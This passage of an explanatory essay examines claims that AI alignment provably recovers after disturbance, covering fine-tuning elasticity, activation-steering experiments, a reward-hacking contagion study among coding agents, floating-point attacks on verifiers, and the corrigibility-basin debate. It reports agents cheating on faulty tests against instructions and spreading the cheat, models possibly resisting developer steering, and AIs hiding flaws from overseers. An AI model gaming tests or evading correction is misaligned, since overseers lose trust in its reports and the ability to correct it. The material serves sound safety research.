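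The theorem describes a model fitted to all three data sets together. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only D₃, and its loss has no term that pulls the weights towards the pre-training data. The proof also assumes that the data follow a Pareto distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as its main limitation. So the evidence for the claim about real fine-tuning comes from experiments.

The first experiment fine-tuned three Llama models on three data sets and saved the weights after each third of the training. It then trained earlier versions on answers from later ones (forward), and later versions on answers from earlier ones (backward). Backward training gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, by a margin that ranged from large (0.167 against 0.235) to negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). However, the two directions use different target texts, and the loss also depends on how predictable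 those texts are. If the less-trained model writes more predictable answers, the backward loss will be lower even if the models have no tendency to return to their earlier state.

The second experiment trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started safer, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the models nearing their pre-trained behaviour. They found the same pattern with positive and negative film reviews. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pre-training. But unsafe examples teach unsafe answers regardless of pre-training, so this experiment can't fully distinguish returning to old behaviour from learning new behaviour.

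Harmless data make a cleaner test. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, selected in three ways. One selection contained the examples with the largest gradients, meaning those that push the weights hardest. They then measured the KL divergence, a measure of how much two models' predicted probabilities differ, from the pre-trained and the aligned versions:

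| Model | Examples used | Divergence from pre-trained | Divergence from aligned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Near the median gradient | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
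| Llama-3.1-8B | Near the median gradient | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

Before this fine-tuning, the attack success rates were 2.1% for Qwen and 3.2% for Llama. The examples with the largest gradients left both models less safe and closer to their pre-trained versions, as elasticity predicts. They also narrowed Qwen's safety basin. Llama still stayed much closer to its aligned version than to its pre-trained one.

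The evidence on direction is weaker. Bach and colleagues compared the gradients with the direction from aligned to pre-trained weights, looking only at the weights that alignment had changed most. In one part of Qwen's last layer, the average cosine was 0.119 for the largest gradients and 0.104 for medium-sized ones, and the middle layers showed no difference. Many of the high-gradient examples also called for very short answers, whereas an aligned model writes long ones. Some of the shift may therefore reflect the format of answers rather than their safety.

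These experiments make it unsafe to assume that further training has its fixed point at the aligned behaviour. A proof that a model returns to that behaviour after perturbation would have to establish this. None of the experiments establishes a basin of attraction around the pre-trained model.

### Steering the activations

Each token a language model writes becomes input for the next, so a disturbance to its activations can affect the rest of an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) tested whether models get back on topic after such a disturbance. They asked five models to explain 38 everyday and technical subjects. They disturbed the models through activation steering, adding a fixed vector to one layer's activations at every token of the answer.

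Each vector represented a concept unrelated to the task, such as cooking terms during an explanation of how to organise a closet. The vectors came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many, often interpretable, features. For each concept, the researchers set the vector's strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

In some answers, the model interrupted itself with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and tried again. In one, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while steering pushed it towards the topic of body positions. Its first attempt, about standing, sitting and lying down, scored 0. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave an explanation that scored 75, although this still included a stray reference to a law of optics. Because the steering never stopped, the model could be expected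 at most to return close to a good answer.

Such recoveries were rare. Of 4,877 steered answers, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4%, and restarted and improved in 3.8%. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, did so in under 1%. When the prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, it restarted in 31.7% of answers, and restarted and improved in 14.8%. About half of the restarts improved the answer with or without the instruction, so the instruction made restarts more frequent but no more likely to succeed.

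Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 answers, so steering causes the restarts. Steering with vectors built from Wikipedia text, rather than from the autoencoder, produced a similar restart rate of 3.6%.

McKenzie and colleagues tested whether a model detects the change in its activations or just notices that its text is off-topic. They had an unsteered copy of the model continue the openings of steered answers. The copy restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. With steering still on, the model restarted in 2–3% of cases, and about 50% of those succeeded. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and recovery is easier once the disturbance stops. The openings came from answers in which the steered model had restarted, so the copy's rates may be lower for disturbed answers in general.

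A further control tested why the answer stays on topic after a restart while steering continues. A steered continuation scored 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage from an unsteered model, and 54.5 after the model's own corrected text. On-topic text alone accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may occur because the correction is especially effective as context, or because some process inside the model counteracts the steering.

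McKenzie and colleagues also found 26 features whose activity differs between on-topic and off-topic answers. Setting these features to zero lowered the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%, while setting random features of similar activity to zero did not lower it. The 26 features contribute to visible recovery, but most of it still occurs without them.

The model also recovered only within a narrow range of steering strengths. Weak steering left little to correct, while strong steering produced repetitive text from which the model seldom recovered. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on artificial examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but its restarts succeeded no more often than before.

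The 3.8% counts only visible restarts, so it excludes cases where a model returned to the subject without one. The experiment covered only five models from two families, so it can't show whether size, architecture or training explains the higher rate in Llama-3.3-70B. The desired set in these tests was defined by relevance, not safety. The researchers did not steer models towards harmful behaviour, and they point out that a model able to resist steering might also resist a developer who steers it for safety.

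### A proved region of return, tested

None of these experiments on weights and activations had a proved region of return to compare with. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (Jiang, Zang and Yu, 2026) had one for a model of about 171 million parameters. This model generates text differently, starting with a random vector at every position and moving all the vectors in small steps towards token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens.

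If u is the vector at one position, scaled to remove the effect of the noise schedule, a step has the form

u → χu + (1 − χ)m.

Here m is the network's current prediction, an average of the embeddings weighted by their tokens' probabilities, and χ, between 0 and 1, is the next noise level divided by the current one. If u and m are both within a distance R of some embedding e, so is any weighted average of them. Therefore u stays within R of e as long as m does.

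Jiang and colleagues set R to a quarter of the smallest distance between any two embeddings, so every other embedding is clearly further from u than e is. As the noise falls, the model's formula gives more probability to the nearest token, so m approaches e and u follows. The network also adds scores that reflect the surrounding text and may favour another token. The theorem therefore requires the noise to be low enough at the start that closeness outweighs these scores. Jiang and colleagues prove that the scores have a finite limit, but the proof doesn't give its value.

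In the trained model R was about 0.466. The researchers displaced vectors from their final embeddings in random directions, 98,304 times in all, and ran 16 more steps:

| Initial distance | Mean final distance, as a share of the initial mean | Largest distance reached |
|---|---|---|
| R/4 | 5.5% | 2.23R |
| R/2 | 3.6% | 2.23R |
| R | 2.7% | 2.24R |

With perfect predictions, every distance would have shrunk to 1.8% of its initial value. The vectors came close to that on average, but in each group at least one reached a distance more than twice the theorem's radius. The ball of that radius is therefore not a certified region for this model at this noise level.

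The theorem remains correct because it applies only when its conditions hold. For the starting noise used in the test, its formula shows that the conditions fail only if the network's scores favour a wrong token by roughly 2,570 or more. That margin is enormous, because the model takes exponentials of these scores to get probabilities. Either some scores were that extreme or rounding errors disturbed the calculation. Looking only at the averages would not have revealed the problem.

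Even a perfect result would have been modest, because the test begins after the model has settled on its tokens, and returning to the same token preserves the original word whether it was right or wrong.

### Cheating that stays in the context

The state also includes the context, which is all the text a model is processing. Context matters most for AI agents, which are models that use tools and often work in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) perturbed the context of such agents by showing them a teammate's cheating.

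The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They were instructed not to get around the tests and to report any task they could not complete as specified. Reward hacking, or cheating, here means writing code that passes the faulty test. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that had been accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

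To test whether the effect outlasts the exposure, Vaid gave the agents a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, against 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% baseline. The weights had never changed, and most of the disturbance was in the conversation and disappeared with it. But starting a new conversation is an outside intervention, and the agents that kept their context did not recover on their own.

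Correcting the record only partly helped. Adding a line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. One explanation is that agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test.

Warnings from honest teammates worked better, especially if the record did not mark the cheat as accepted. After one warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label and 82% when it was marked as accepted. In a separate experiment with unlabelled records and one cheater, the number of cheating agents fell from 61 of 80 without a warning to 12 with one warning and 2 with two.

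Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On one problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, whereas in a recovering system the disturbance would have shrunk. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share that cheated after three rounds was 12%.

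The spread of cheating depended heavily on the task. In the networks that worked on another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, even though those networks also contained a planted cheater. All the tasks in the study involved code with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating would start to spread in ordinary use.

The effect also differed between models. GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time without an accepted cheat in the record and 86% of the time with one. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the rates were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 had nothing to recover from, since it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

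## Checking a claim of provable recovery

The theorem about continuous language flows was correct, but the trained model did not meet its conditions. A reader can often find such a mismatch without following the proof line by line. The seven questions below run from those that need only the theorem's statement to those that need access to the running system, so a claim that fails early takes little work to reject.

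### Seven questions

1. Is the state something the deployed system has, and does the system keep updating it? A claim fails here if it refers to "the alignment state" without explaining how to read that state from weights, activations or text. It also fails if the state is the weights and nobody trains the model after release, because no update rule then exists to bring them back.

2. Did anyone compute the contraction factor or the decrease condition, or is it an assumption? *Adaptive Data-Knowledge Alignment in Genetic Perturbation Prediction* (2025) describes a system that combines a neural network with a knowledge base. It calls convergence "guaranteed" on the assumption that every update brings both parts closer to their joint prediction, which is nearly the conclusion itself. Its report that runs settled within two or three rounds is useful evidence, but it isn't a proof.

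3. Does the condition hold everywhere a perturbation can take the state? Constants estimated from sampled states are a sign of failure, and so is a Jacobian evaluated only at the fixed point. The proved region has to contain the largest perturbation and any further distance the state travels before it returns.

4. Is the fixed point in the desired set? The sign of failure is a proof that derives a unique fixed point and then simply calls it "aligned" or "optimal". *Learning Robust Visuomotor Policies via Dynamics Alignment* (2025), on robots guided by cameras, instead gives a separate bound on the distance between the fixed point and an expert's observation. For any contraction, Banach's proof supplies a similar bound: if one undisturbed step moves a state known to be good by s, the fixed point is within s/(1 − c) of that state.

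5. Does the class of perturbations include the worst case and changes to the update rule itself? Tests with random noise alone are not enough, because language models that tolerate large random changes to their weights can fail after tiny directed ones. If a fault can reach the training data, the reward or the code that applies corrections, it changes F. A contraction proof then limits how far the fixed point moves, but does not show that it moves back.

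6. Are the constants small enough to matter? "For some c below 1" is a warning sign. If an operator needs the error to fall to a hundredth within 10 steps, c can be at most 0.63. When disturbances of size d continue, d/(1 − c) also has to fit inside the desired set.

7. Does the proof cover the program that runs? It fails here if it concerns exact numbers, a noise-free update or a simulator, and has no term for rounding, random sampling or model error.

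### Exact proofs and rounded programs

In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so a computer working from left to right calculates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ as 0. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. Parallel hardware may change the order of operations from run to run, so a network can give different outputs for the same input.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to search for inputs that refute a verifier's claims about a trained network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in response. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Verifying in exact arithmetic doesn't solve this problem, because the network has the property in exact arithmetic but not when deployed.

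This problem can also affect networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested an image-classifier certifier that does its own calculations exactly. It computes a limit L on how fast the gap between two classes' scores can change, and certifies an image if the winning class leads by more than L times the permitted change ε. Murray found false certificates for all three ordinary networks in the test, but only for ε between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual values of 0.141 to 0.3, a search among test images found none.

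Murray then added 1,000,000 to every unit in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in 32-bit arithmetic it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For a similarly altered network that classified small colour photographs, at least 370 certificates (7.9%) were false. Rounding was harmless in practice for the ordinary networks, but an attacker who supplies the weights could exploit it.

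Murray bounds the rounding error over all permitted inputs and requires a correspondingly larger lead. A recovery proof can include the rounding error in the disturbance term d. Suppose a computer applies x → 0.9x and rounds each result to two decimals. A state at 0.04 moves to 0.036, which rounds back to 0.04, so the state never reaches 0. The rounded rule has several fixed points, so it is no longer a contraction. But rounding adds an error of at most 0.005 per step, so the state still returns to within 0.005/(1 − 0.9) = 0.05 of zero. *TAO* (2025) similarly checks neural-network computations across different hardware by accepting any result within a tolerance set for each operation.

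### A constructed argument that assumes its conclusion

The following argument is a constructed example of a common form:

> Alignment is an operator that contracts towards the aligned state and projects onto safe behaviour, so the model always recovers.

Some published proposals resemble it. *Metagoals Endowing* (2024) uses results such as the contraction mapping theorem as the basis for methods to keep a self-modifying AI's goals stable, though it concedes that the problem has no fully general and realistic solution. *Alpay Algebra IV* (2025) proposes writing documents whose meaning is a fixed point "that the AI will converge to".

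Written out, the constructed argument needs five premises:

1. Every condition the model can be in is a point x in a complete space with a distance.
2. One round of alignment is a map A that multiplies every distance by at most c, where c is below 1.
3. The aligned state x* is a fixed point of A.
4. Safe behaviour is a closed convex set S that contains x*, and the projection P onto S is nonexpansive in the same distance.
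5. Perturbations change only x, and the model keeps following the rule x → P(A(x)) afterwards.

The theorem is valid. A is a contraction with factor c and the projection P is nonexpansive in the same distance, so applying A and then P is also a contraction with factor c. Both maps leave x* unchanged, so after k rounds the distance to x* is at most cᵏ times its original value.

Now let x* be a state in which the model deceives its users, and let S be a set of deceptive behaviours. The same proof shows that the model always returns to deception, so the claim that it returns to *alignment* comes entirely from the premises. Premises 2 and 3 together imply that every round brings every state closer to the aligned one. The projection isn't needed for convergence, because A alone would bring the state to x*.

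If x is a network's weights and distance is Euclidean, premise 2 is also false over the whole space for standard gradient training. Swapping two non-identical hidden units, along with their connections, gives different weights but the same outputs, and training updates both versions in the same way. If one version is a fixed point, so is the other, but a contraction can have only one. The premise might still hold in a smaller region or for a distance between behaviours, but the argument would need a specific region or distance.

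Each premise calls for its own evidence:

| Premise | Measurement that would support it |
|---|---|
| State and distance | A procedure that computes x for a real model, and a tested link between distance from x* and the rate of harmful behaviour |
| Contraction | An upper bound on how much one round can stretch any displacement in a stated region. As a first test, perturbed copies trained on the same data should move closer together |
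| Fixed point | A model that behaves well continues to do so after many undisturbed rounds, including on tests that played no part in its training |
| Projection | A reliable test of whether a model is in S, and a way to compute the nearest point. If S is convex, averages of safe models should also be safe |
| Same rule after a perturbation | Faults planted in the training data, the reward and the projection code, followed by a check that the model still returns |

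The fixed-point test matters especially because the experiments on elasticity suggest that further training can move a model back towards its behaviour before alignment.

### The basin of corrigibility

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a well-known informal argument for why errors should shrink. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he calls an AI agent corrigible if it helps people correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. He claims that a sufficiently corrigible agent tends to become more corrigible over time, so corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction.

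The argument concerns agents that help design their successors. An agent generally prefers successors that share its own preferences, so if it has a distorted version of its overseer's preferences, it will pass the distortion on. A corrigible agent instead wants its successors to share the overseer's actual preferences. It may know these only roughly, but it knows that the overseer would want that rough understanding to improve.

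Christiano argues that an agent can easily predict that people object to being misled and want the off switch to work, even without a detailed model of them, and that more capable agents should predict this better. In terms of a recovery proof, an ordinary agent follows x → x, which preserves every error, while a corrigible agent follows a rule that shrinks errors.

Christiano calls the argument "not at all formal" and accepts that some small changes to a mind would take it out of the basin, so developers would have to design agents whose likely successors stay inside. Corrigibility learned from data can also fail in unfamiliar situations. The argument also doesn't cover agents that accept correction only as a means to long-term goals they share with the overseer, because a slight difference in goals could make such an agent an adversary.

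One objection is that the overseer may want the wrong things. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (Wei Dai, 2022) gives the examples of people who avoid arguments against their moral beliefs and leaders who prefer advisers who agree with them. For corrigibility to be safe, the overseer and the AI together would need to converge to good values despite these distortions. But if they would, AIs that try to learn human values directly might benefit from the same basin of attraction, and corrigibility would lose some of its advantage. *The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018) argues that strong corrigibility requires working out what people value, especially when an AI makes powerful, long-term decisions.

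A commenter replied to Dai that the basin may be narrow in some directions and wide in others, so a careful process that checks its own reasoning could stay inside it. Another suggested that corrigibility at least avoids making today's mistakes permanent. Dai answered that an overseer with bad attitudes to changing their own values could still make those mistakes permanent.

Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, doubts that the errors keep shrinking. Once engineers have fixed every flaw that their tests reveal, those tests can't help them find the remaining flaws, which appear only under other conditions. Gillen compares this to testing a cargo ship on a lake and then promising that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. An AI would face the equivalent of the storm after it has run large research projects, redesigned parts of itself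 and thought hard about its aims.

Suppose an AI has 100 flaws, 90 of which show up in tests, and each round of correction repairs, on average, half of the remaining visible flaws. After ten rounds, an average of 0.09 visible flaws remain, along with all 10 hidden ones. The test results suggest rapid convergence, but the contraction factor for the hidden flaws is 1.

Commenters asked why a corrigible AI couldn't report such a flaw as it began to appear. One pointed out that people often lose their religion in stages. Gillen accepts that some changes would be gradual enough to catch, but expects many to happen quickly once the AI turns its attention to them. Gillen thinks better tools for inspecting models would help somewhat, but developers may train away the warning signs without knowing whether they have removed the cause.

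Gillen concludes that this route is "near guaranteed to fail". He reached that estimate by imagining possible failures and judging how plausible they are, and he admits this method could be biased in either direction. The objection establishes that good test results are weak evidence about conditions the tests can't reproduce, but not how many hidden flaws a real system would have.

Harms (2024), in *0. CAST*, defended the basin with a different argument. Harms argued that training an agent to satisfy people's immediate preferences does not produce corrigibility, so developers should make corrigibility the agent's only goal. Gillen has since reported some success in persuading Harms that iterative testing will miss the main problems.

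Another difficulty is where the corrections come from. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, notes that a person cannot inspect the billions of plans an AI might consider, so a learned imitation of that person would have to judge them. If the imitation differs from the person, the AI may converge to what the imitation approves of.

The number of dimensions also matters. A basin has to pull back displacements in every direction, so checking each weight separately is not enough. The rule x → 0.5x + 0.6y, y → 0.6x + 0.5y initially shortens a push along either axis, but an equal push to x and y grows by 10% at every step. Still, having many dimensions doesn't make a basin unlikely if one mechanism works in all of them, as halving every coordinate does. In Christiano's argument, that mechanism is the agent's own preference for being corrected. A perturbation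 that weakens this preference is the difficult case, because the agent relies on the preference to repair the damage.

### What a proof of corrigibility would need

The state would have to include the AI's weights and memory, the training process and the overseers' beliefs, since the AI can influence all of them. The update rule F would be one full round in which the AI works and reports, the overseers test it, and their corrections produce the next version. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* (Dearnaley, 2024) begins a list of requirements with the AI's willingness to update its own goals. A proof would have to show that every round preserves this willingness.

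It would also need a measure V of how far the AI is from being corrigible. One candidate is the highest probability, over a stated class of situations, that the AI hides a flaw or blocks a correction. The proof would have to show that

V(F(x)) ≤ c·V(x) + d

for every state where V is at most r. Here d allows for new flaws introduced in each round, and c·r + d must be at most r so that no round leaves the region. With c = 0.5, d = 0.01 and r = 0.1, an AI that starts with a 10% chance of hiding a flaw or blocking a correction would approach a limit of at most 2%. To answer Dai's objection, the proof would also have to show that low values of V lead to good outcomes.

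Nobody can currently compute this V, because it covers situations that developers cannot stage. But developers could plant known flaws in a series of increasingly capable models and record the share that the models and their overseers repair in each round. A steady or rising share would support Christiano, and a falling share would support Gillen. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, though.

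### Wording a claim

A claim should use "provably" only for what the theorem covers, and state the main conditions in the same sentence. A claim based on tests should give the number of trials and explain how the testers chose the perturbations. If a system recovers in all of N independent random trials, its failure rate for perturbations drawn the same way is below about 3/N, with 95% confidence. So 300 successes in 300 trials limit that rate to about 1%, but they give no limit for perturbations that an attacker chooses.

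The certified quadrotor controller is an example. The strong version of the sentence below is a much more limited claim than the weak one, but the proof supports it.

Weak: "The controller provably returns the drone to hovering after a disturbance."

An example of a strong claim is "In a quadrotor model without motor limits, the controller provably reduces a single displacement of up to about 5.6 centimetres from hovering to less than a tenth of its initial size within 43 seconds."
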